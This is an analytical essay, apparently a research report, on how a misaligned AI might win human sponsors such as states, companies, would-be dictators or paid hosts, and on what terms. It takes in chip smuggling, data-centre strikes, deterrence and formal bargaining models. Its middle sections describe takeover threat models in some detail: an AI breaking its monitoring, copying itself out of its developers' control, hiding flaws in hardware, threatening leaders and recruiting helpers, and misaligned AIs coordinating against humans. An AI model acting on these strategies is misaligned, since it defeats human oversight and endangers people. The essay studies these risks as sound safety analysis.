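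Those chips could run many copies of an AI, but they would be poorly suited to training a better one. Scher and colleagues say that developing frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips that must constantly exchange data. Each chip in one of Nvidia's current racks can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, according to Epoch AI. A fast home internet connection carries about a tenth of a gigabyte a second. Researchers have trained smaller models over the internet, so slow connections do not make training impossible, but they put a scattered AI at a severe disadvantage.

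The network would also depend on the outside economy for everything, including electricity. Each machine could last for years if its owner kept paying the bills, but the network would need new chips to run more copies of the AI. With new chips, it could keep adding copies until someone noticed, and each additional host would be another person who might report it.

The table compares the four sponsors. The estimates of how long each could last without imports assume that nobody attacks it.

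| | China | North Korea | AI company | Scattered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Ample | Ample land, poor electricity supply | Large sites that depend on outside power or fuel | Small sites on the public grid |
| Chips | Makes some, imports many | Imports all | Large stock, buys replacements | Buys in small lots |
| Repair skills | Strong | Few specialists | Strong | Uneven |
| Raw materials | Large industry, some imports | Coal and some minerals | Buys all | Buys all |
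| Money | Ample | Limited | Ample until the government intervenes | Wages, gifts and the AI's earnings |
| Protection | Large armed forces, nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Depends on its government | Concealment |
| Time without imports | Indefinite if chipmaking machines keep working | Up to about ten years with enough spares | Days if it loses outside power | Years if the grid stays on |
| Growth | Yes, but slow | No | Yes, until discovery | A little, while it can buy chips |

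### How well have chip export controls held?

Outsiders could try to cut off a sponsor's supply of chips. The best evidence on whether this would work comes from American controls on chip exports to China. The United States imposed the first sweeping restrictions in October 2022, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. It tightened them a year later but left several legal ways around them.

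One way for Chinese customers to use advanced chips was to rent remote access from companies in Singapore and some other countries, which could buy the chips without a licence. In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It also required overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify their users. It is too early to know how well these rules will work.

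Reuters reports that the American government also licensed direct sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These included Nvidia's H200, which has about the same calculating power as the H100 but more memory. If all the chips arrived, they would provide at least as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. However, some licensed chips may not be delivered, and China discourages its companies from buying American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

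Smuggling brought in many more chips, though the exact number is unknown. *Chip Smuggling* (2026) repeats an Epoch AI estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, potentially a third of China's computing capacity. Investigators have documented far less. The research group C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, so its figure is a minimum.

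Court cases show how the smuggling works. In one American case, a network used buyers who hid the real customer. It relabelled the chips with an invented brand and described them on export forms as generic computer parts. One man and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling at least $160 million worth, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). In another, prosecutors allege that people at the server company Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion of AI servers to a company in Bangkok and shipped them to China. They allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels from the real servers to dummy ones left for inspectors to find. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that officials told Bloomberg Nvidia should have noticed that the Bangkok company lacked the data centre space for so many machines. Nvidia disputes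 this and says it has followed the rules.

Export controls on China have restricted chipmaking equipment more effectively than finished chips. The most advanced lithography machines come from one company, are hard to hide and need regular servicing, whereas a server fits in a shipping container and can run for years without its manufacturer's help. The controls have therefore kept Huawei far behind Nvidia but haven't stopped China from building up computing power equivalent to millions of H100 chips.

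Smuggling could supply enough chips for a small sponsor. Even the lower estimate of chips smuggled into China is 29 times the number needed for a 10,000-chip data centre. But those smugglers were selling to ordinary technology companies and research institutes. Governments would probably try much harder to stop sales to a state that openly sheltered a misaligned AI, and some sellers might refuse. If the United States and China led a joint effort to track chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, North Korea could lose its most convenient source. Such an effort would be much weaker if China were the sponsor.

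### Attacks on data centres

An embargo works slowly because chips last so long, but sabotage or an air strike could stop a data centre at once. Data centres are easy to damage because their cooling units, generators and gas turbines usually stand in the open, so attackers do not have to hit the servers. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and forced them offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war.

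After further strikes, Amazon expected repairs to its Middle East data centres to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. A sponsor under embargo would take longer to obtain new cooling equipment, especially if it had no industry of its own. But it could prepare by spreading its chips over more sites, storing spare parts and installing air defences. If the chips were widely scattered, few sites would be worth a missile, so outsiders would have to rely on police and informers.

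### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of such attacks could discourage states from racing to build superintelligence, an idea they called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a country that controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, and that if it lost control of the system, the others would still be in danger. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If each state expected this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

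MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that discouraged the superpowers from attacking each other during the Cold War. However, MAIM relies on attacking first: states would start with milder forms of sabotage against another state's AI project and escalate if it continued. They would agree in advance on some of the activities that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of such an activity is a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human involvement. They also recommend inspections and other ways for states to monitor each other's projects.

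Some of their argument applies directly to a sponsor. They point out that advanced data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They also count loss of control as a reason to intervene, so a rival might act even if it did not think the sponsor wanted to dominate anyone.

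But MAIM is designed to stop a project before it produces a dangerous AI, whereas a sponsor would be helping one that already exists. The AI could have copies at other sites or in other countries, so destroying one data centre might not be enough. Outsiders might also fail to recognise what was happening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes the difficulty of monitoring a rival's progress, and a secret arrangement with a misaligned AI could be even harder to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to similar objections that deterrence can work without precise thresholds, since an uncertain risk of sabotage also affects a rival's decisions. That risk helps to discourage governments from sponsoring the AI, but outsiders would still have to find out where it was running before they could sabotage it.

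Nuclear weapons make the threat to attack AI sites much less credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay published by a RAND project, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would also have to start a war on uncertain intelligence. Mazarr worries that both sides would watch each other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could trigger an attack. The objection is strong if the sponsor is China, because its computing capacity is spread over many sites.

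If North Korea had only one or two AI data centres, another state could destroy them with conventional weapons, but it would have to decide whether North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons. Ukraine has repeatedly struck air bases and oil refineries in Russia, and India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025, without causing a nuclear war. But these attacks were limited, and none was aimed at something the target's government considered essential to its survival. A regime that relied on an AI for its defence might consider the AI's data centres essential.

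Outsiders might also believe their own survival was at stake, which would make them more willing to take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes could turn to preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival in other ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this as a flaw in MAIM, because a threatened state might see few alternatives to nuclear escalation if sabotage were impossible or did too little damage. The threat against a nuclear-armed sponsor is therefore most believable when both sides are most afraid, which is also when carrying it out would be most dangerous.

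Outsiders would have safer options, such as blocking shipments, punishing companies that helped the sponsor and trying to disrupt its computers remotely. Mazarr proposes that states focus on making their own societies harder to harm, which would also limit what a misaligned AI could do from inside a sponsor's territory. A blockade could prevent North Korea from expanding a data centre, but the AI could keep running for years if the country had already stored enough spare parts.

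## Why would anyone supply a misaligned AI?

A state or company that could keep a misaligned AI running would still need a reason to do so. Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, gave the fullest account of such reasons in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He said his estimate of the chance of a forcible AI takeover by any route varied from day to day between one in four and one in five. The figure and the scenario are his judgement, and he supports them mainly with historical comparisons.

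### Shulman's bargain

Shulman imagines AI systems that have already broken the software meant to monitor and correct them. They could keep this secret while people went on building data centres, factories and robots, and take over once this infrastructure could supply everything the AIs needed. Until then, nearly everyone, including the AIs' developers, would be supplying misaligned AIs without knowing it. Because large data centres are easy to find and attack, Shulman expects a misaligned AI to begin in secret if it can.

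Some AI systems might not be able to wait for full automation, because people might discover them or developers might replace them with newer models that had different goals. An AI that acted early would need someone to shelter it after its developers had turned against it.

In Shulman's scenario, the AI copies itself out of its developers' control and approaches governments that lag behind in AI or are on bad terms with the leading powers, such as North Korea, Russia and China. The AI asks for infrastructure and for workers to build robots and data centres that it will control. In return, it offers technology that would help the country catch up. Shulman thinks the knowledge contained in such an AI might be worth as much as the planet, so it would have a lot to offer.

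The government would have little reason to trust the AI's promises, so the AI would hand over some things up front whose value the government could check for itself. It would also point out that if the government refused, the leading powers would keep pulling ahead, or some other country would take the deal.

Shulman adds that the AI could back its offer with threats. An AI that could kill as many people as a nuclear war would deal with governments as another great power does, not as a criminal deals with the police. It could spare those who cooperated and threaten leaders personally as well as their countries. The same threats would discourage other states from bombing its data centres.

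Shulman also argues that an AI needs fewer allies if it can make them stronger. His example is the American wars against Iraq, where he recalls a loss ratio of about 100 to 1 in America's favor in the initial fighting, largely because American weapons were better aimed. An AI could improve an ally's existing weapons through better software before it built any new ones. If the ally quickly became too dangerous to attack, the AI could expand its industry on the ally's territory.

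Better software from the AI would help a small sponsor most with protection, which is the hardest thing for it to provide. A country with only one or two AI data centres would be less vulnerable to an air strike if the AI had improved its defences. Better software would do much less to relieve the country's shortages of chips and spare parts.

### Would any government be so foolish?

Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to think it wise to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China and Russia would turn down such a "faustian bargain". But he accepted that an AI might get help by pretending to be human, for example by posing as a criminal gang that could not rent servers from Amazon.

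Shulman answered that one might hope so, but that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could ask why it should obey officials it had no part in electing. It could say that it had nothing against keeping humanity alive and would treat its helpers better than everyone else. A very powerful AI could keep that promise while giving up little, so the promise would not be absurd. The AI might also negotiate better than any human politician and know far more about the people across the table.

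Patel gave Lyndon Johnson as an example of how far political deception can go. For decades, Johnson persuaded conservative southern politicians that he was on their side, and they helped him rise. As president, he did the opposite of what they expected. Shulman added the example of the conquistadors, who defeated the Aztecs with forces made up mostly of local allies. But he said people resist persuasion a good deal, and he counted it as only one of the tools an AI would have.

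Shulman's argument about rivals does not require a leader to trust the AI or even to like the deal. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a government values its present situation at 100, a deal with the AI at 60, and being left out while a rival makes the deal at 20. If *q* is the probability that a rival will accept, refusing is worth:

100 × (1 − *q*) + 20 × *q* = 100 − 80*q*

The government does better by accepting whenever *q* is more than 0.5. It would prefer that nobody made the deal, but it makes it anyway because it expects someone else to. A regime that feared it was about to fall might value its present situation at only 50, and it would accept even if certain that every rival would refuse. Patel's objection is therefore stronger for secure governments than for desperate ones.

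Governments could lower *q* by agreeing in advance to refuse such offers and to tell each other about them. Shulman thinks the major powers have an obvious common interest in preventing AI from overthrowing them all, but his scenario assumes that distrust has kept them from acting on it. The AI would have a strong incentive to exaggerate *q*, and a government that received a secret offer could not easily find out who else had received one.

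But making offers would be dangerous for the AI. A government could report it to the United States in exchange for sanctions relief, perhaps after collecting the first gifts. If the AI approached ten governments and each independently had a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Threats might keep some governments quiet. Even so, an AI that wanted to stay hidden would do better to approach only one or two, and then its warning that others were about to accept would be a bluff.

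The gifts would not remove the problem of trust either. A government can test whether a drug works or a missile hits its target, but it can much less easily tell whether the missile's software contains a hidden flaw, and in Shulman's own scenario AI systems plant such flaws in the machines they design. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard theory of the causes of war to analyze conflict between people and AI. He expects the two sides to misjudge each other because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure.

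Of the countries on Shulman's list, China has many AI specialists who could examine what the AI gave it, but it needs the AI less because it has its own AI industry. North Korea would gain far more from the deal but would be much worse at checking what it received. The government most likely to accept is therefore also one of the easiest to cheat. No government is known to have received such an offer.

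### Leaders who want power for themselves

Helping a misaligned AI could be terrible for a country but attractive to its leader. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. The paper points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. An AI workforce that did these jobs and obeyed one person would remove that restraint.

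Forethought is mainly concerned with AI that obeys the leader, but it also considers a leader who attempts a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. It thinks such a coup might succeed at first, before the AI systems took power themselves. It thinks this kind of coup is less likely if the AI is obviously misaligned, because a would-be dictator wouldn't want to use AI that plans to replace him.

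A sponsor of this kind need not be an isolated state. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. Such people already control large data centres or the forces that guard them. An AI that won one of them over would not need to escape abroad, because its sponsor could keep it where it was and might be able to buy it more chips.

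Heads of state and company executives have everyday reasons to want AI systems that put their instructions first, even if they aren't planning a coup. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Forethought suggests that leaders might think seriously about seizing power only once they saw a clear opportunity, and an AI seeking a sponsor could show them one.

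A coup may also need few human participants. According to Forethought, some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters stopped the rest of the armed forces from intervening.

All this depends on AI much more capable than the best human experts at things like military planning and hacking. Much of it also depends on governments and armies already using such AI. Given those conditions, personal ambition is a more plausible motive than the national advantage in Shulman's bargain, because the leader thinks he is getting a loyal AI and doesn't have to bargain with a rogue one. If he learned after the coup that the AI wasn't loyal, he might still hesitate to switch it off, since he could face prison or death without it.

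Forethought recommends that developers audit their AI systems for secret loyalties to particular people, but warns that such loyalties could be very hard to detect. The same audits might uncover an AI with goals of its own, because it too would have to hide what it was working towards.

### Working for pay

Most of the people who kept a misaligned AI running would be doing a job and would have no say in any bargain. RentAHuman, a hiring site where AI agents can pay people to run errands, gives some evidence of how readily people take work from software. In early December 2026, it advertised more than 787,000 profiles, up from 539,000 registered workers in February. Studies of the tasks on offer are more informative than these counts.

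*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined 303 public listings from February 2026, 99 of which came through channels intended for software rather than through the website. People can use those channels too, so this does not prove that an AI decided to post the listings. The median payment was $25. The listings attracted 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, but employers had filled only about 300.

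Applicants could not tell who was hiring them. The site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels. Workers also saw only a description of the task, not its purpose. The researchers' screening rules flagged 52 listings for abuses such as impersonation and fraudulent accounts, and all but one of those flags were correct.

By the end of May, most employers on RentAHuman still seemed to be people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 tasks, nearly all of them from that site. Just under half involved doing something in the physical world. Only 72 carried a label naming an AI agent or bot as the employer, and they were posted under just 20 account names. The labels are unreliable, but they give little sign that many employers were AIs. Employers had cancelled more than half of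 the tasks, and two competing sites listed almost none.

Some AI agents seem to have hired people. Semafor describes an agent that paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low at a convention the agent was helping to run. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, the start-up investor, mentions a trial of an AI-managed laundromat. But in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing, and The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes the site as probably a gimmick.

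This evidence supports the claim that an AI could probably find people to do small physical jobs without telling them who it was. It comes nowhere near showing that people would knowingly keep a hostile AI alive. Delivering beer is legal, takes an hour and harms nobody, whereas running a data centre for a rogue AI would take skill and commitment, and in most countries it could mean prison.

A sponsor's main workforce, such as its power station crews, would not have to volunteer for anything. Their cooperation is therefore easier to take for granted than that of the hosts in a scattered network, who would each have to choose to take part.

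### Sympathy for AI

Some people might help an AI because they thought it deserved help. Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, summarised his views on AI risk in 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of posts he began in 2020. He does not think that having unintended goals makes an AI system any less deserving of life and liberty. He also expects that no single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks AI systems with unintended goals will instead campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, and that people may well be better off as a result.

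People can sympathize with AI systems without being this optimistic. Shulman, who worries a great deal about takeover, also thinks that people should come to give AI systems moral consideration. He thinks a society that treats intelligent beings as property indefinitely is a bad goal. Someone could hold that view and still oppose a rogue AI, but the AI could use the same argument to recruit helpers.

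If Barnett is right, people who supplied an AI that had unintended goals would usually be doing ordinary business and would need no special motive. But an AI that wanted to live peacefully among people and an AI that wanted to take over could behave the same way while they were weak. Both would keep their promises, obey the law and ask for more freedom, so a person who supported rights for the peaceful AI could end up helping the one that wanted to take over.

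There is already evidence that people will organise on behalf of an AI model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. The Decoder reports that thousands of users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon made the old model available again to some of them. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it had heard from paying users who needed more time to move their work to another model and who preferred GPT-4o. It announced that it would retire the model in February.

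Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest, written by 381 accounts over nine days. According to The Decoder, she found that some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, while others mourned the model as they would a dead friend. These losses turned into a collective protest because users felt OpenAI had taken away their choice.

The second campaign went further. The #keep4o movement's organisers called GPT-4o's retirement a "calculated breach of trust" in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). A petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to release the model so that users could run it themselves. If OpenAI had agreed, it could no longer have switched GPT-4o off.

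OpenAI did not agree. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, though software developers could still pay to use it. In May, the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking OpenAI to restore access and reported, by its own count, more than a million posts and 1,300 personal testimonies.

Only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o, according to an OpenAI figure reported by PiunikaWeb (2026). But that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, far more than the few thousand workers that a small fragment might need. Most of them would never have done more than sign a petition, though, and few probably knew how to maintain a data centre.

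These users were also defending a product they believed was good for them. They used lawful means, such as petitions and complaints, and did not think GPT-4o was hostile to anyone. The campaign shows that attachment can lead people to oppose a developer's decision to retire a model, but it is weak evidence that they would stand by an AI that had openly turned against humanity. It is better evidence that users would oppose a shutdown at an earlier stage, when the developer says a model is dangerous and they do not believe it.

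### Public fear

Polls suggest that most people would be unwilling to help a misaligned AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly.

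Fear this widespread would make open sponsorship very difficult in a democracy. A government that admitted to sheltering a rogue AI could expect strikes, resignations and leaks. A company would probably lose customers and staff even before the police acted. Public fear also gives politicians a reason to agree to refuse jointly, which would lower *q* in the calculation above.

However, a misaligned AI would not need majority support. The United States has about 270 million adults, and if 99.9% of them refused to help, 270,000 would remain. They would be scattered across the country in all sorts of jobs, so they would not form a ready workforce, but the AI could search among them for the few in useful positions.

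The polls are also weak evidence about the countries Shulman thinks an AI would approach. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* surveyed 32 countries and found that people in Asia were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In a dictatorship, public opinion would matter less because a handful of people could make the decision and keep it secret.

Fear can even work in the AI's favour, because someone who believes an AI is about to win may decide it is safer to side with it. The threats Shulman describes rely on this reaction.

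### Is there a single human side?

The idea that humans would refuse to supply a misaligned AI assumes that they would see themselves as a single side in a conflict. Barnett discussed this assumption online with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt thought it quite likely that rogue AI systems would at least try to ally with some humans, and that the humans opposing them would use AI too. Both sides might then include humans and AI systems. He added that the AI systems opposing the rogue ones could also be misaligned and might not care much which side won.

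Barnett replied that it would make no sense to treat misalignment as the main problem in such a conflict. AI systems would differ in their values, as people do, and each would be aligned with some people and misaligned with others. An AI that served North Korea would be aligned with North Korea, and other countries would wish it were not. Barnett sees wars mainly as failures of the institutions that keep the peace. He argued that the law lets agents with very different values live together, and that agents may fight constantly when they lack such institutions.

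Greenblatt gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea. The escape would be a technical failure to make the AI do what OpenAI intended, and better technical methods could prevent it. He agreed that ending every human conflict would also help, because the AI would then have no group to join, but he thought this might be much harder.

The two disagree about what to call the cause, but both expect that humans could end up on different sides. Barnett's description fits an AI that really shares its sponsor's aims, but not Shulman's bargain, in which the AI has its own goals and helps North Korea only in exchange for what it needs. A sponsor that believed such an AI was aligned with it would be making the same mistake as the leader who thinks his AI is loyal.

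The AI systems might also be less divided than Barnett and Greenblatt suppose. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that extremely capable AI systems would side with each other even if they had different goals. According to the paper, they would all arrive at the same methods of reasoning, because some methods are better than others. Each could then predict the others' actions by examining its own reasoning, so they could coordinate without exchanging messages.

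One weakness in this argument is that any member of such an alliance could betray the rest to humans for a reward. Humans can make offers openly and back them with contracts and courts, whereas an AI plotting to break the law cannot ask a court to enforce its promises to the other plotters. It is uncertain whether people would offer enough to tempt a member to defect. The argument also assumes AI systems far beyond human ability, which would probably need human help least. An AI that still relied on repair crews might not be able to predict its rivals as well as those systems could.

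If several misaligned AI systems competed, each might look for its own human sponsors. Some governments might then accept help from one AI for protection against another, and they could see this as defending their people rather than betraying humanity.

Greenblatt thought the basic question was whether human groups would form a cartel to control human labour, agreeing not to undercut one another, or would ally with different AI systems. He considered a complete cartel much less likely because human groups are already in conflict. An authority strong enough to force them all to comply would frighten many people, and some might side with the AI to resist it.

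But the cartel would only need to control chokepoints, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them, rather than all human labour. An agreement among the few companies that supply them would be much easier to reach and police, though it would not stop a sponsor from running the chips it already had.

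## Who would hold the upper hand in the bargain?

An AI and a sponsor that both wanted a deal would still have to agree on its terms. Mohseni's model of bargaining between people and AI offers a way to work out which side would do better. The model is mathematical and provides no evidence about real AI systems. It mostly treats humanity as a single party, so applying it to one sponsor goes beyond what Mohseni proves and changes some of the answers.

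### How the model works

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest, 1 − *x*. In Mohseni's calculations, the human payoff is:

1 − e^(−*sx*)

Here *s* is human productivity, or how much people can do with a given amount of resources. The payoff rises from 0 towards 1, and each extra bit of resources adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1) and their productivity was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. AI raises productivity, so people can be just as well off with fewer resources. If *s* is 5, a share of 0.2 gives them the same payoff of 0.63.

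In the model, the AI uses its resources to pursue its own goal, and its capability is how much it achieves with each unit. To be fully productive, it needs people to have at least a *sustaining share*, enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, the AI can produce only a fraction θ, its *independence*, of what it otherwise would. θ ranges from 0, if the AI can do nothing without people, to 1, if it loses nothing when they stop cooperating. Cotra's barely self-sufficient AI population would have a θ above 0 but well below 1.

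Each side also has a *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. The AI's is what it could achieve with all the resources and no human help. Humans would lose some of their earlier payoff, either through war or because an AI could outbid them for land and energy. In the examples below, humans lose half their earlier payoff in a conflict, so their disagreement point is 0.32.

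The last ingredient is the AI's *bargaining power*, *p*, which covers advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. The two sides settle on the share that maximises:

(human gain)^(1 − *p*) × (AI gain)^*p*

Each side's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement point. When *p* is 0.5, the two gains count equally. As *p* approaches 1, the AI gets the best terms that humans would still accept.

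### When can both sides gain?

An AI that does not care about people will pay them only for what they add to its output. If it gives them a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it produces a fraction 1 − *x* of the most it could produce. Without them, it produces a fraction θ of that maximum. It therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is below 1 − θ.

Humans are better off than before AI only if their share is above the one that restores their earlier payoff. The share must also be large enough to sustain their work. A deal can therefore leave both sides better off only if:

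θ < 1 − (the larger of the restoring share and the sustaining share)

The AI's capability does not appear in this condition. A more capable AI gains more from human help but could also do more without that help, and the two effects cancel out. Capability matters only if it changes something else, most obviously θ.

Suppose that human productivity is 5 and the sustaining share is 0.1. Humans then need 0.2 of the resources to be as well off as before, so θ must be below 0.8 for a deal to benefit both sides. If θ is 0.5, the AI does better than it would alone as long as it gives away less than half the resources, so any human share between 0.2 and 0.5 benefits both. At 0.3, for example, humans have a payoff of 0.78, and the AI produces 70% of its maximum instead of 50%.

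If θ is 0.85, the AI will give people at most 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 they need, so no deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. The two sides might still make a deal, because people would compare the offer with what would happen if they refused. A share of 0.15 gives them a payoff of 0.53, which is worse than the 0.63 they had before AI but much better than the 0.32 they would get if refusing led to conflict. They would refuse only if conflict would lower their payoff by less than about 16% from its level before AI.

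One objection comes from comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith uses it to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs alongside superior AI, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so θ is below 1. To stay as well off as before, people have to add more than it costs to keep them that way.

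### What if the AI is the better bargainer?

Even if a deal would benefit both sides, they may not reach it. Suppose θ is 0, so the AI depends completely on people, but it has overwhelming bargaining power. It will offer the smallest share that keeps people working, 0.1, which gives them a payoff of 0.39. They will accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32, but they end up far below their earlier 0.63.

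The AI's dependence on people does not protect them here, because they would lose more if bargaining broke down than if they accepted a bad deal. If conflict reduced their earlier payoff by only a fifth, their disagreement point would be 0.51, and the AI would have to offer them at least that much.

The table gives the human payoff for different levels of independence and bargaining power, with the human share in brackets. It uses the same assumptions as before, including that conflict halves humans' earlier payoff.

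| AI's independence | Equal bargaining power (*p* = 0.5) | Strong AI (*p* = 0.85) | Overwhelming AI (*p* close to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.84 (0.36) | 0.60 (0.18) | 0.39 (0.10) |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.70 (0.24) | 0.48 (0.13) | 0.39 (0.10) |
| θ = 0.85 | 0.43 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.10) | 0.39 (0.10) |

Only two of the nine payoffs are above 0.63, and both require the AI to have no more bargaining power than people. Mohseni found a similar pattern when he tried 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities.

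The model does not explain where bargaining power comes from. Shulman expects an AI to negotiate better than any politician, which would make *p* high. But an AI that developers were hunting might need a deal quickly, and that impatience would lower *p*.

The table also follows the convention of treating whatever a bargainer could get elsewhere as its disagreement point, which is a disputed assumption about how threats work. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that an alternative should not affect the deal unless the bargainer would actually take it, and their experiment supported this view better than the conventional one.

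Suppose two people are dividing $100 and one of them could get $30 by leaving. An equal split would give that person $50, so a threat to leave for $30 is not believable, and they should get only $50. If they could get $60 by leaving, the threat would be believable, and they should get $60. The conventional method instead gives the person with the $30 option that $30 plus half of the remaining $70, or $65 in total.

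The same reasoning could help people while the AI's independence is moderate. With equal bargaining power and θ = 0, the AI keeps 64% of the resources. If it could produce only 50% of its maximum alone, it would have no reason to leave the deal, so the human share might stay at 36% instead of falling to 24%. At θ = 0.85, the AI would do better alone than with 64%, and people could get no more than 15%. The condition for a deal that benefits both sides stays the same, because it depends only on what each side could gain, not on how they divide it.

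### Several suppliers or several AIs

A supplier's bargaining position is much weaker if the AI can get the same thing from someone else. In Mohseni's case of several identical groups, each group states the payoff it wants, and the AI chooses the group that asks for the least. If one group asks for 0.5, another can ask for 0.45 and still do better than its disagreement point of 0.32. The first can then ask for 0.4, and so on, until the winner gets only 0.32.

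However much an AI depends on an input, its suppliers keep their leverage only if the AI can't get that input elsewhere. An AI that could do nothing without electricity would still have to concede very little for it if several states could provide it.

Real sponsors would not be identical. If their disagreement points (their payoffs without a deal) differ, the sponsor with the lowest one wins the contract but gets at most the second-lowest. Suppose that three states have disagreement points of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The state at 0.2 can underbid the others, but it can get no more than 0.3, because the second state would undercut any higher bid.

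Competition among AIs has the opposite effect. Suppose several AIs want to work with the same human supplier, which can work with only one of them. Each will keep raising its offer until the supplier's share reaches 1 − θ, where winning is no better than losing. No AI will offer more than that, because the help isn't worth more to it. If θ is 0.5, the supplier gets half the resources and a payoff of 0.92. If θ is 0.85, even the strongest competition gives the supplier only 0.15 of the resources and a payoff of 0.53.

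There could be several AIs and several willing sponsors, and the scarcer side would probably get better terms. If three AIs needed protection and only one state would give it, that state could ask for a lot. An AI that could choose among three similar states could offer them very little, so an AI has another reason to exaggerate how many other sponsors are interested.

### A small group that controls the supply

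Mohseni also works through a case in which 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. This elite bargains with the AI and the other 95% over how to divide everything. He gives the AI half the bargaining power, the elite 35% and everyone else 15%. In a conflict, the elite would lose 20% of its earlier payoff and everyone else would lose 80% of theirs.

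He then asks how much the AI would have to care about people for each group to be no worse off than before. He measures this on a scale from 0, for an AI that cares only about its own goal, to 1, for one that cares only about human welfare. The exact numbers depend on the units, but comparing them can show how far apart the two groups are.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.81 | 0.96 |

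The elite does not need the AI to care about it at all until θ passes 0.92. One reason is that satisfying a small group takes few resources. In this example, AI has made people ten times as productive, so the elite needs only 0.5% of the world's resources to be as well off as before, plus the 5% it uses up supplying the AI. Everyone else would need 9.5%.

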